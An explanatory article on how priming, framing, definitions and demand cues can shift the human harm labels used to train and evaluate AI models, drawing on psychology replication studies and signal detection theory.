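# Priming and framing effects on human harm judgments used to train and evaluate AI models

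## How people's harm judgments become data for AI models

Companies and researchers who build AI systems pay people to judge whether text, images and AI outputs are offensive, toxic, unsafe or harmful. They use these judgments to teach models what to avoid, and later as the standard for testing them. Each judgment depends on the content, the person judging it and how the question is asked. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied the influence of how questions are asked for decades, largely under the names priming and framing. Machine learning researchers took it up late, even though a model trained on the ratings can pick up the effects of the questionnaire.

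In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave their annotators, the people who label content, a tutorial with an example tweet. Its author announces a new apartment in downtown Columbus and calls the reader a "bitch". The study defined hate speech as expressing hatred towards a targeted group or intending to demean, humiliate or insult its members. The tweet does neither, so the tutorial classified it as offensive language, which the study defined as anything "highly offensive to certain individuals or groups" that falls short of hate speech. If one annotator were asked only about hate speech and another only about offensive language, their labels for the same tweet would differ. A later user of the data who sees only 0s and 1s in a column headed "harmful" cannot tell which question produced each label.

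### From a rating to a model

The process starts with an item: a post, an image, a prompt, a model's response or a pair of responses. The annotator sees it within an annotation instrument, which is everything else on the screen, including the instructions, definitions and examples, the wording of the question, the answer options, the layout and the order in which things appear. The tutorial with the Columbus tweet, for example, contained both definitions, sample tweets that met one, both or neither, and an exception for people who repeat a hateful term to object to it. Annotators could reopen the definitions at any time.

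Then the annotator answers with a yes or no, a point on a scale, or a choice between two responses. Fine gradations in these answers often disappear soon afterwards. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scales that run from a strong preference for response A to a strong preference for response B. A five-point scale allows a tie, unlike an eight-point scale. The AI company Anthropic used eight points in its early work, then reduced the answers to a choice of A or B for training, so "slightly better" and "far better" became the same piece of data.

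Several people usually rate the same item, and projects commonly merge their answers by taking the majority for yes-or-no labels and the mean for scores. The choice of rule can change the label. Suppose three annotators score a response 2, 3 and 10 for harm on a ten-point scale, and the project counts a score of 5 or more as harmful. The response is acceptable by majority, because two of the three scores are below 5, but harmful by the mean, which is 5. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) observe in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotation teams often treat the merged label as a stand-in for the truth. Some researchers skip the merging, as Kern and colleagues did when they trained their models on every individual answer.

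The labels have three main uses. The first is as preference data, which records which of two or more model responses people preferred or how they scored them. A developer trains a reward model to predict those choices, then uses its scores to adjust the language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert points out that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternatives shown, so it can still be harmful.

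In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output to find its faults. Red-team labels record whether each attempt worked, which someone has to judge. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators used a shared rubric to score the safety of outputs out of ten, and cases with large discrepancies went to a second round of human review. The researchers then converted the final scores into yes-or-no labels. The attack success rate is the share of attempts whose output is labeled harmful, so it depends on the cutoff used to convert the scores.

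A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers compare models. Its labels serve as an answer key or as a check on whoever grades the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and gave "harmlessness" as an example of a target with a contested definition. The instrument used to collect labels for such a target deserves more scrutiny than it would in an arithmetic test. Safety classifiers, which sort content into safe and unsafe, also learn from human labels.

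### How much of this work people still do

Much of the testing now relies on AI judges, which are language models instructed to score other models' output. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, catalogued 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a test for language models. Between January–August 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share of papers with an AI judge rose from 25.8% to 40.3%, while the share in which people scored outputs directly fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. The 4.7% figure understates human involvement, because Wang separately categorizes benchmarks that compare outputs with a stored answer key, even when people wrote the key.

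Research on text generation shows a more even split. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found that 46% of the 2025 papers they analysed used AI judges and 43% used human evaluation, down from 51%. Only 16% checked the AI judge against people. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports that the share of papers at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, that used both people and AI judges to rate the same qualities was 4% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Researchers now also use human ratings to check AI judges, though irregularly.

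Safety tests vary just as much. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to score all ten safety benchmarks. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, used GPT-4o as the judge and checked it by having eighteen bilingual annotators label a 5% sample (3,000 responses), using guidelines that mirrored GPT-4o's prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly gave the AI annotators of its preference data nearly the same guideline as its human annotators.

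Sharing a guideline makes sense if both groups are meant to answer the same question, but a badly worded instruction can then push both in the same direction, and comparing their answers will not expose it. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026), which introduces a Chinese safety benchmark, argues that human labels are needed because the same class of models now generates training data, produces benchmarks and judges the results. However, human labelers are independent of these models only to the extent that their instructions are. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI feedback in the newest models' preference data as unknown.

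### Four ways to change a label without changing the item

Priming means bringing an idea to mind before a judgment in a way that may influence it. For example, an annotator who has just read about an arson attack may see a threat in an ambiguous joke about matches that they might have judged harmless an hour earlier. The news story is a prime because it may affect the judgment without being part of the joke or the question the annotator is answering.

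Framing means presenting the same item or question in different words or from a different side. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeat the classic illustration of a treatment with a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". Kern and colleagues give an example from survey research, where the question is whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television or whether it should "allow" them. A harm-rating version would ask one group "Is this response harmful?" and another "Is this response safe?" These questions may not be exact opposites. Someone might think a half-right answer about drug doses isn't harmful but still hesitate to call it safe, and could answer no to both without contradiction. Anyone who reports a framing effect is also claiming that the two wordings are versions of the same question, and needs to defend that claim separately.

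A definition effect is a change in labels that occurs because annotators answered a different question, such as whether a post is "hateful" instead of whether it is "offensive". The Columbus tweet is an example. Definitions can also differ when the word is the same. Two projects may both ask about "toxic" comments, with one counting swearing as toxic and the other counting only attacks on people.

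A demand characteristic is a cue that suggests to participants which answer the researcher wants. For example, the heading "Help us catch dangerous AI" on an instruction page makes it fairly clear, without defining "dangerous", that the team hopes to find dangerous behavior. An annotator who wants to help may then mark doubtful cases as dangerous.

Real instruments mix priming with demand characteristics. A content warning above an item may bring harm to mind (priming) and may also hint that the researchers already consider the item harmful (a demand characteristic). An experiment that only adds or removes the warning cannot separate the two effects.

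### When a changed label is an error

Kern and colleagues introduced the term "annotation sensitivity" for the way labels, and models trained on them, depend on how the labels were collected. The term covers all such changes, including those that are not faults. An annotator who calls the Columbus tweet offensive and an annotator who says it is not hate speech can both be right. It is a mistake, however, to later combine the two labels into one category or to interpret a difference between two datasets as a change in the world.

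When a label changes between equivalent wordings, rather than between different definitions, the annotator has given two answers to the same question. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to test AI annotators in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They count the labels that change when a rival definition replaces the original, and compare that number with the number that change after a paraphrase, which they call the paraphrase floor. Without the second count, a researcher cannot tell how much of the first came from the new definition and how much from the new wording. The same logic applies to human annotators.

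An answer can be unstable without being careless. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations the question makes prominent. Such an answer reflects something the person cares about, even if another wording would have brought out other considerations. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no view and reply because the form requires it. A project might drop the non-attitudes, but it would do better to improve the question that produced the constructed preferences.

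Repeated ratings from a single instrument will not reveal its effect, and a little notation shows why. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a true value plus errors from different sources:

label = true value of the item + item error + annotator error + situational error

Item error comes from ambiguous or difficult content, annotator error from a person's consistent leanings or lack of expertise, and situational error from passing conditions such as tiredness. Chew and colleagues extend the model to subjective tasks by letting each annotator have their own true answer. The model has no separate term for the instrument. If everyone on a project reads the same instructions, an effect of those instructions shifts all the labels together and looks like a property of the items. This effect can be detected only when a second group labels the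 same items with a different instrument. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) draw the corresponding distinction between reliability, which is consistency when one task design is repeated, and sensitivity, which concerns stability across several designs that a reasonable researcher might have chosen.

### Prevalence and agreement

Studies of these effects often report prevalence, the share of items that receive the harmful label. If 300 of 1,000 posts get it, prevalence is 30%. This number depends on how the labels are collected as well as on the posts. If annotators lower their threshold, the severity at which they start to call an item harmful, prevalence rises even though the posts haven't changed. Prevalence also depends on how the labels are counted. If each post has three annotators and exactly one calls it harmful, a third of the individual answers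 are "harmful", but prevalence by majority vote is zero.

Equal prevalence under two instruments does not prove that the labels match, either. One instrument could add fifty harmful labels and remove fifty others.

Agreement coefficients measure how far labels agree beyond chance. They correct for a problem with plain percentages, which is that people who rarely use a label will agree most of the time by accident. For two annotators, Cohen's kappa is

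kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each mark 10 of 100 posts as harmful and have 5 of those in common, they agree on 90 posts, the 5 both marked and the 85 neither marked. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had marked half the posts as harmful, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. Kappa is therefore easiest to interpret alongside the share of posts marked harmful.

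Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators and to scales as well as categories. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and negative values mean that people disagree more than chance would predict. GPT-4o and the human annotators in *IndicSafe* reached an average kappa of 0.64. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, report an alpha of −0.203 on one of the scales that three psychiatrists used to rate AI responses about mental health. Readers seldom see such figures for the data behind deployed models. Jafari, Rust and colleagues cite a review of major RLHF papers, most of which left agreement statistics out of their methods.

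Harvey and colleagues warn against treating agreement as evidence of validity, meaning that the labels capture the intended concept, because annotators can share a misreading or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Two groups given different instructions could each reach a kappa of 0.8 among themselves while one marks 20% of the posts as harmful and the other marks 35%.

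## What psychology has found about priming and framing

Psychologists have tested priming and framing for about half a century. Large replication studies have mostly failed to find the priming effects that social psychologists reported from the 1970s onward, at least when the prime was subtle. Several framing effects replicated easily in the same kind of study. It therefore matters whether a prediction that an annotation instrument will or won't change harm judgments is based on the priming evidence or the framing evidence.

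### Trait words and a man called Donald

In a 1950 experiment, students rated a new instructor more favorably when the experimenter had introduced him as "warm" rather than "cold". The students may have seen the instructor differently, or they may have gone along with the experimenter's opinion, which would make the introduction a demand characteristic. *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation* (Higgins, Rholes and Jones, 1977) tried to rule out the second explanation by hiding the trait words in a separate task.

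Sixty Princeton students took part in what they believed were two unrelated studies. In the "perception" study, they named the background colors of slides while holding a word in memory, and four of the ten words were personality traits. In the "reading comprehension" study, they then read about Donald, who has climbed Mt. McKinley, feels no need to rely on anyone and rarely changes his mind. Higgins and colleagues had tested these descriptions on other students and kept those that the students summed up with a flattering word, such as "persistent", about as often as with an unflattering one, such as "stubborn".

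Ten students memorized "adventurous", "self-confident", "independent" and "persistent", then described Donald in their own words. Seven described him in mostly positive terms and one in mostly negative terms. Among the ten who had memorized "reckless", "conceited", "aloof" and "stubborn", the numbers were reversed. More than half of the words the students chose were synonyms of the memorized words, so the students were not just repeating what they had heard. Trait words that didn't fit Donald, such as "neat" or "clumsy", had no comparable effect, which counts against the idea that pleasant words just put people in a generous mood.

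The students also rated how desirable a person Donald was, on a scale from −5 to +5. The positive and negative groups differed by half a point right after reading and by 1.8 points ten to fourteen days later. Higgins and colleagues suggested that the students had at first noticed the slant in their own descriptions and discounted it.

Srull and Wyer (1979) applied the idea to hostility, which is closer to harm. Their participants underlined three words out of four to make a sentence, such as "break his nose" from "hand break his nose". For some people 80% of the sentences were hostile, and for others 20%. Everyone then read about a man named Donald, whose actions included making a waitress replace all the silverware because it was dirty. They rated his hostility, and then the hostility of single ambiguous acts, such as refusing to let a salesperson into the house. In the conditions that later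 researchers chose to repeat, the 80% group rated both Donald and the ambiguous acts about three points higher than the 20% group did, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Three points is a very large effect for such a mild manipulation, and the evidence for it was weak. The experiment divided 96 people among 24 combinations of conditions, with only four people in each. The published statistics may also contain an error, as Wyer acknowledged decades later.

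### Repeating the hostility experiment

*Registered Replication Report* (McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment in 26 laboratories. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they fixed the procedure and analysis in advance, and Wyer reviewed the plan. The main analysis covered 5,610 people in the 22 laboratories that recruited enough participants. As in the original, people unscrambled 30 sentences, of which either 24 or 6 were hostile. The researchers renamed Donald "Ronald" because by then "Donald" might have made people think of Donald Trump.

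People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Ronald 0.08 points more hostile on the 0–10 scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.16. They rated the ambiguous acts 0.08 points less hostile, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.01. The result for the acts is more relevant to annotation, because judging the hostility of one short description after another is close to what annotators do. McCarthy and colleagues calculated that, even if the effect on Ronald is real, an experiment would need 4,362 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

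Before the data came in, Wyer had pointed out that a difference in procedure might matter. The original participants worked in small groups in a laboratory and thought they were helping with a separate study, while the new ones sat in lecture halls with a long booklet of tasks and may have hurried. *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, 2021) addressed this objection by repeating the experiment at 29 sites, nearly all of them laboratories. It also widened the contrast by comparing 24 hostile sentences with none, instead of with 6. Each site ran one version with the standard materials and, in case those were outdated, another with sentences and a story pretested on local participants.

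The difference was 0.09 standard deviations with the standard materials and 0.06 with the local ones, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Inattention or botched data is unlikely to explain the missing effect, because the same participants' data showed the expected patterns elsewhere. The men were about 8 cm taller than the women, and people who called reading a hobby reported reading more books. One weakness is that the analysis left out about a third of participants, more of them from the hostile condition, partly for suspecting that the sentences had influenced their ratings. But some exclusion of this kind is needed to test a theory in which the prime works unnoticed.

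### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, usually as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. DeCoster and Claypool's 2004 meta-analysis found an effect of *d* = 0.35 for trait priming like that in the Donald study. It didn't assess publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than others.

Most later meta-analyses concern behavior instead of judgment. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, gathered 352 effects from 133 studies in which people saw words connected with an action or goal, such as "achieve", and then did a measurable task, such as solving puzzles. The average effect was again about 0.35, and it was larger when people valued the goal. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, extended the search to primes that do not name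 an action, such as money or God. They found an average effect of 0.37 across 351 studies and concluded that priming is real and robust.

Dai and colleagues' own corrections for publication bias leave the size of the average effect in doubt. If statistically significant results were much more likely to reach the meta-analysis regardless of their direction, the estimate falls to 0.27. If only significant results in the predicted direction had that advantage, it falls to 0.03. The second assumption seems more natural, since researchers in this field hope for results in the direction their theory predicts. The 13 effects from preregistered studies averaged 0.02. Dai and colleagues reply that 13 effects are too few to be conclusive, and that people who run replications also make choices that can hide a true effect.

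A larger set of replications makes that reply harder to defend. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 attempts to repeat priming experiments as exactly as possible. When the new team included an author of the original study, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, with an average effect of 0.40. Independent teams made the other 52 attempts, and none succeeded. Their average effect was 0.002, even though the 70 replications averaged 434 people, compared with 63 in the original studies.

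Defenders of priming argue that the effects depend on delicate conditions that the original researchers know how to create. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that all 52 independent attempts must then have missed those conditions, and that an effect only its discoverers can produce is of doubtful value to anyone else. The independent results deserve more weight here because annotation projects are run by outsiders who have no special skill in priming and usually no interest in producing it.

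Semantic priming, in which reading a word makes related words easier to retrieve, has held up very well. For example, people recognize "doctor" faster after reading "nurse" than after reading "cat". *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) tested the effect with 25,163 participants in 19 languages and found it again. But the measure is how fast people respond to a word, and faster recognition of "threat" doesn't show that a person will call more comments threatening. The hostility replications failed to reproduce an effect of priming on judgments.

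McCarthy and colleagues also suggested that designs might work better than theirs if each person saw many primes and gave a judgment shortly after each one. An annotation queue is somewhat similar, since each item comes seconds after the last. The failures with scrambled sentences are therefore weak evidence about whether one comment affects the rating of the next.

### The disease problem

A framing experiment changes the wording of the question itself, so the change doesn't need to go unnoticed to have an effect. The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Under Program A, 200 people would be saved. Under Program B, there was a one-third probability that all 600 would be saved and a two-thirds probability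 that nobody would be. Of those asked, 72% chose Program A and 28% chose Program B.

A second group read about the same disease, but the descriptions of the programs gave the number of people who would die. The first program would result in 400 deaths. The other had a one-third probability of no deaths and a two-thirds probability of 600 deaths. In this group, only 22% chose the certain outcome and 78% chose the gamble.

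Both versions describe the same outcomes: if 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, and the gamble also saves 200 on average. Yet support for the certain outcome was 50 percentage points lower with the "die" wording. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by the starting point that each wording suggests. "Saved" encourages people to compare the outcomes with all 600 dying, so they see gains, and people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble. With "die", the comparison is with everyone living, so people see losses and will often gamble to avoid a sure one. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) described such reversals as violations of invariance, the principle that a rational preference between two options should not depend on how they are described.

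It is debatable whether the two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, and a reader might take it to mean *at least* 200. On that reading, Program A is better than its counterpart in the second version, and preferring it is sensible. Mandel (2014) found that the framing effect disappeared when the options specified "exactly" 200 or 400. This objection concerns what the effect implies about human rationality. Questionnaire writers still face a practical problem, because two wordings that the writer considered interchangeable produced opposite majorities.

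The Many Labs project, whose data Klein and colleagues published, tested 13 published effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including the disease problem, at about half its original size, and the contrast between "forbid" and "allow" questions, which survey researchers first reported in 1941. The two clear failures were both primes: an American flag meant to make people more conservative, and pictures of money meant to make them more accepting of the existing social system. Because the same volunteers took part in all of these tests, unusual or careless participants are unlikely to explain the failures.

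### Framing a single quality

The disease problem involves two options and a risk, but annotators more often judge one thing at a time. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth argued in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (1998) that researchers had been using "framing" for different phenomena, which they separated into three types. The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing. In goal framing, a message stresses either the benefit of doing something or the loss from not doing it, as a leaflet promoting a medical test might. In attribute framing, the wording describes one quality of a single thing in positive or negative terms.

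Levin, Schneider and Gaeth's main example of attribute framing was ground beef. People rate beef labeled "75% lean" more favorably than beef labeled "25% fat", although both labels describe the same beef. The proposed mechanism resembles priming: "lean" brings pleasant associations to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones, and these associations affect the rating. Unlike a prime, however, the label describes the thing being judged, so readers have good reason to use it. Levin and colleagues found attribute framing effects more consistent across studies than the other two types of framing effect.

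Attribute framing also has limits that matter for harm ratings. In the beef research, tasting the meat reduced the effect, presumably because people then had something better than the label to go on. Annotators can usually read the whole comment or response and judge it directly, so attribute framing should matter most where they depend on a summary. Someone told that a chatbot "refuses 95% of dangerous requests" may well rate it more favorably than someone told that it "answers 5% of dangerous requests", if neither has read the answers.

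### Moral dilemmas

Consumers may not care much about fat percentages, and few people have settled views on how to respond to a hypothetical epidemic. Moral judgments might be harder to change through framing. Philosophers and psychologists have tested this mostly with trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In Switch, a bystander can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man.

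Wording affects people's judgments of moral dilemmas. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that people agreed more with an action when the statement mentioned the five people it would save than when it mentioned the one it would kill. Order also affects judgments. People who have just considered Push judge Switch more harshly than people who see Switch first, while order affects judgments of Push less. A plausible reason is that people want to treat similar cases alike, so after condemning one sacrifice they find it awkward to approve the next.

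Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether expertise protects against order effects by giving several pairs of dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. The philosophers' judgments depended on order at least as much as the other groups' did. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some of them seem to have chosen a principle to fit the judgments they had just made.

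In 2015 the same researchers added a version of the disease problem and tried to help the philosophers resist the effects of order and wording. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they knew these problems, had held a stable opinion beforehand, or specialized in the issues involved. Hiring experts as annotators may produce better-informed labels, but order and wording may still influence their judgments.

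Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. Demaree-Cotton (2016) replied that a real effect can leave most judgments unchanged. Suppose 70% of one group approve of an action, and 50% of a similar group approve when they read a different wording. The wording may have changed the answers of only 20 people in every 100. Demaree-Cotton analyzed the published experiments in this way and found that most judgments would have been the same under either frame.

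Demaree-Cotton's critics can point out that, as with prevalence, a difference between groups shows only the net change. A 20-point gap could arise if, out of every 100 people, 30 turned against the action and 10 turned in favor of it. Giving both versions to the same people would help, but they may remember their first answer and stick to it. It is also impossible to tell from a single answer whether that judgment is stable. In her defense, Sinnott-Armstrong's argument requires framing to change judgments often, and evidence that it can change some of them does not establish that.

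Both sides can be right about annotation, because a change of wording may leave most labels the same and still noticeably change the dataset. A 20-point gap in approval leaves a clear majority of individual judgments unchanged, but if the share of items labeled harmful rose from 30% to 50%, a classifier trained on those labels would be very different.

### What carries over to annotation

The hostility experiments are most relevant to incidental influences. An annotator who read about an arson attack before work is in much the same position as someone who has unscrambled hostile sentences. On present evidence, the average effect of such an experience on later ratings is probably close to zero. A project therefore has little reason to worry about the pictures on its login page or an unrelated survey that its annotators completed that morning.

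Annotators are supposed to apply their instructions to the items they label, whereas Srull and Wyer's participants were not supposed to connect the sentences with Donald. The 2021 replication excluded people who suspected an influence. A definition of "harmful" may stay on the screen for hundreds of items, and it can change labels simply because people understand and follow it. The failed replications of subtle priming therefore don't show whether instructions affect labels. Testing that requires experiments on annotation itself. The replications also don't show what happens over a long session, where people may widen their idea of harm as harmful cases become rarer.

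The framing results transfer better to harm rating, because the changed words are in the question in both the experiments and the rating task. Still, the disease problem is a single choice about imaginary lives, and its 50-point reversal is a poor forecast of how much framing would sway someone rating their two-hundredth comment of the day. The allow/forbid contrast and attribute framing are closer to harm rating because both make a small wording change to an ordinary evaluative question.

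Higgins and colleagues hid the trait words so that participants would not simply conform to the experimenter's opinion. But annotators can see from an instruction page, a suggested answer or a content warning what the people running the project consider important. They may conform to it, so the effect could be larger than priming alone would produce.

Priming could also push judgments the other way, because people who notice that something may be biasing them sometimes correct for it, and sometimes overcorrect. DeCoster and Claypool's meta-analysis included nine such effects, which averaged −0.68, a larger shift away from the prime than the usual shift toward it. That estimate comes from few studies and is as exposed to publication bias as the rest. But it is a reason not to assume that a page full of alarming examples will make annotators stricter, since some may decide that the project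 is exaggerating and let borderline items pass.

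## How a small shift in judgment changes a label

A cue that makes annotators slightly stricter or more lenient may have an effect too small to notice on a single item. Its effect on a whole dataset depends on how annotators turn a graded impression into a yes or a no. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1940s and 1950s for problems such as reading radar screens, describes that step. Its simplest version uses only a scale, some random error and a cutoff.

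### A threshold on a noisy scale

Suppose that an item has severity *s*. An annotator who looks at it perceives *s* plus a random error *e*, which varies between annotators and also from one day to the next for the same annotator. The annotator answers "harmful" when

s + e > t

where *t* is the threshold. A mild insult just below *t* will get some "harmful" labels, because the error sometimes pushes it over. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which applies the theory to people who label posts for bullying, stresses that it is a model of behavior. Nobody expects annotators to know their threshold as a number.

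Some projects estimate severity on a continuous scale. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes one example, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which annotators answered ten graded questions about each comment as well as a yes-or-no question about hate speech. A statistical model used the graded answers to estimate how severe each comment was and, separately, how lenient each annotator was. Leniency is close to what *t* stands for here, since two people can find a comment equally severe and still label it differently.

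If an expert has also judged the items, a researcher can measure how well annotators separate harmful from harmless content. *Fairness On The Ground* does this with two error rates, the share of harmless posts that annotators flag (false alarms) and the share of harmful posts that they miss:

t = z(1 − false alarm rate)

d′ = t − z(miss rate)

The inverse normal function, z, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") is the difference in perceived severity between the average harmless post and the average harmful post, measured in standard deviations within each group. If annotators flag 16% of harmless posts and miss 16% of harmful ones, *t* is about 1 and d′ is about 2.

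### Three routes from a cue to a label

A cue can move the threshold. If a warning lowers *t* by 0.3 in the example above, false alarms rise from 16% to 24%, and hits, the harmful posts that annotators correctly flag, rise from 84% to 90%, while d′ stays at 2. The sign of a threshold shift is that both rates move together across all kinds of content.

Laboratory participants can make large shifts of this kind when asked. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, people became more cautious about reporting a target, which moved their measured threshold by 0.86 standard deviations and lowered both their hits and their false alarms. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell when a target was present, also rose from 2.0 to 2.31, so a small change in d′ doesn't rule out a shift in threshold.

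Alternatively, the cue can change how severe some items look. Suppose a notice about eating disorders makes jokes about dieting seem worse but doesn't affect how people read ethnic slurs, so that only the labels for the diet jokes change. If the expert considers most of those jokes harmful, hits rise while false alarms barely change, and d′ goes up. If the expert considers most of them harmless, false alarms rise and d′ goes down. To detect this, a researcher has to compare types of item, and should preferably choose those types before seeing the labels.

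If the cue makes everything look worse by the same amount, the labels are the same as they would be with a lower threshold. Each label depends only on the gap between *s* and *t*, so adding 0.3 to every item's severity has the same effect as subtracting 0.3 from *t*. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. They simulated ten observers who called lines of 5 cm and 7 cm "short" or "long" with a cutoff of 6 cm, and made the lines look 13% longer or shorter. The simulated illusion changed only perception, yet it shifted the measured threshold and not d′. Simulating a biased response instead of the illusion gave similar results. In many published experiments, researchers had wrongly taken a change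 in the measured threshold as proof that perception stayed the same.

Finally, the cue may change the answer annotators report without changing their private judgment. A demand characteristic, such as a hint that the researchers want "harmful" labels, can have this effect. Obviously harmless items can sometimes reveal it. Suppose annotators who would have answered "not harmful" instead click "harmful" 10% of the time, regardless of content. A greeting that 1% of annotators flagged before would then be flagged about 11% of the time. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 would raise that 1% only to about 2%.

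The check fails if annotators change their answers only when they are unsure. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* (Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon, 2013) describes an experiment in which people judged whether the middle one of three blobs sat above or below the line through the other two. When uncertain, participants sometimes guessed freely and sometimes followed a rule of answering "up". The rule shifted the curve relating the blob's position to the share of "up" answers without changing its slope. A rule of "when in doubt, mark it harmful" should do the same to harm labels, and nobody could tell from the labels alone whether the annotators had come to see the doubtful items as harmful.

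### Looking behind the answer

To tell whether a person's judgment changed or only their report of it, researchers need a second kind of evidence. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, showed people a line and then asked them either to say whether it was longer than a reference line or to reproduce its length. Participants learned which task they had only after seeing the line. The researchers tried to bias them in three ways: adding Müller-Lyer arrowheads, penalizing the two kinds of mistake unequally, and making long or short lines more common.

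All three manipulations changed the decisions, by 0.67 standard deviations for the illusion, 1.08 for the penalties and 0.79 for the unequal mix. Only the illusion changed the reproduced lengths (by 1.29, against −0.12 for the penalties and 0.15 for the mix). The penalties and the mix therefore changed what people answered without noticeably changing what they saw. In further experiments, the biases from the penalties and the mix were strongest in people's fastest answers, while the illusion affected fast and slow answers about equally. The researchers nevertheless concluded that fitting models to response times is not enough on its own to determine whether a bias is perceptual.

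An annotation project could copy this design by asking for a yes or no on some items and a severity score on others, and telling annotators which to give only after they have read the item. The analogy is imperfect because a severity score is also a judgment about harm, so an annotator who wants to please can inflate it too. Asking which of two comments is worse removes the cutoff from the question, but annotators may still choose the answer they think is wanted.

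Reversing the question takes less work. *Shape perception enhances perceived contrast* reports an experiment in which people judged one type of disk brighter than another. If they had just been choosing the disk they recognized, they should have chosen it just as often when asked which disk was *darker*. None of the seven people retested did so, and the measured effect hardly changed (8.1%, against 8.6% before). A labeling project could likewise ask half its annotators whether a comment "is harmful" and half whether it "is not harmful". This would catch a habit of clicking "yes", but it would miss annotators who deliberately label comments harmful because they think the researchers want that.

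Morgan and colleagues recommend mixing trials so that no simple guessing rule can reproduce the expected effect. A harm-rating study might mix items for which the cue should raise perceived severity with items for which it should lower it, in an order that annotators can't predict. An annotator who marks every doubtful case as harmful would then get the second group wrong.

### Converting prevalence into a threshold shift

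Most annotation studies lack an expert's answers and report only prevalence. If perceived severity follows a normal distribution, prevalence is the area to the right of the threshold, so the threshold must lie at z(1 − p). The threshold shift between two conditions with prevalences p₁ and p₂ is

threshold shift = z(1 − p₁) − z(1 − p₂)

A positive result means that annotators had a lower threshold in the second condition. At a prevalence of 30%, the threshold is z(0.70), or 0.52. Lowering it by 0.3 to 0.22 leaves about 41% of a normal distribution above it. At a prevalence of 5%, the same shift lowers the threshold from 1.64 to 1.34, leaving about 9% above it. In percentage points, the first cue would seem nearly three times as strong as the second (11 points versus 4), although both moved the threshold equally far.

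| Prevalence before | After a 0.1 shift | After a 0.3 shift | After a 0.5 shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| 30% | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| 50% | 54% | 62% | 69% |

The formula also applies to differences between annotators. In the experiment by Reiter and colleagues, GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% of 3,000 tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labeled 39.8% of the same tweets, which corresponds to a threshold shift of 0.63.

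Statisticians use the same transformation to combine studies that report averages with studies that report percentages. *Effect-Size Indices for Dichotomized Outcomes in Meta-Analysis* (Sánchez-Meca, Marín-Martínez and Chacón-Moscoso, 2003) tested seven ways of recovering a standardized difference from two percentages, using simulated data, some of it non-normal. The two that performed well were this transformation and an index based on the logistic distribution.

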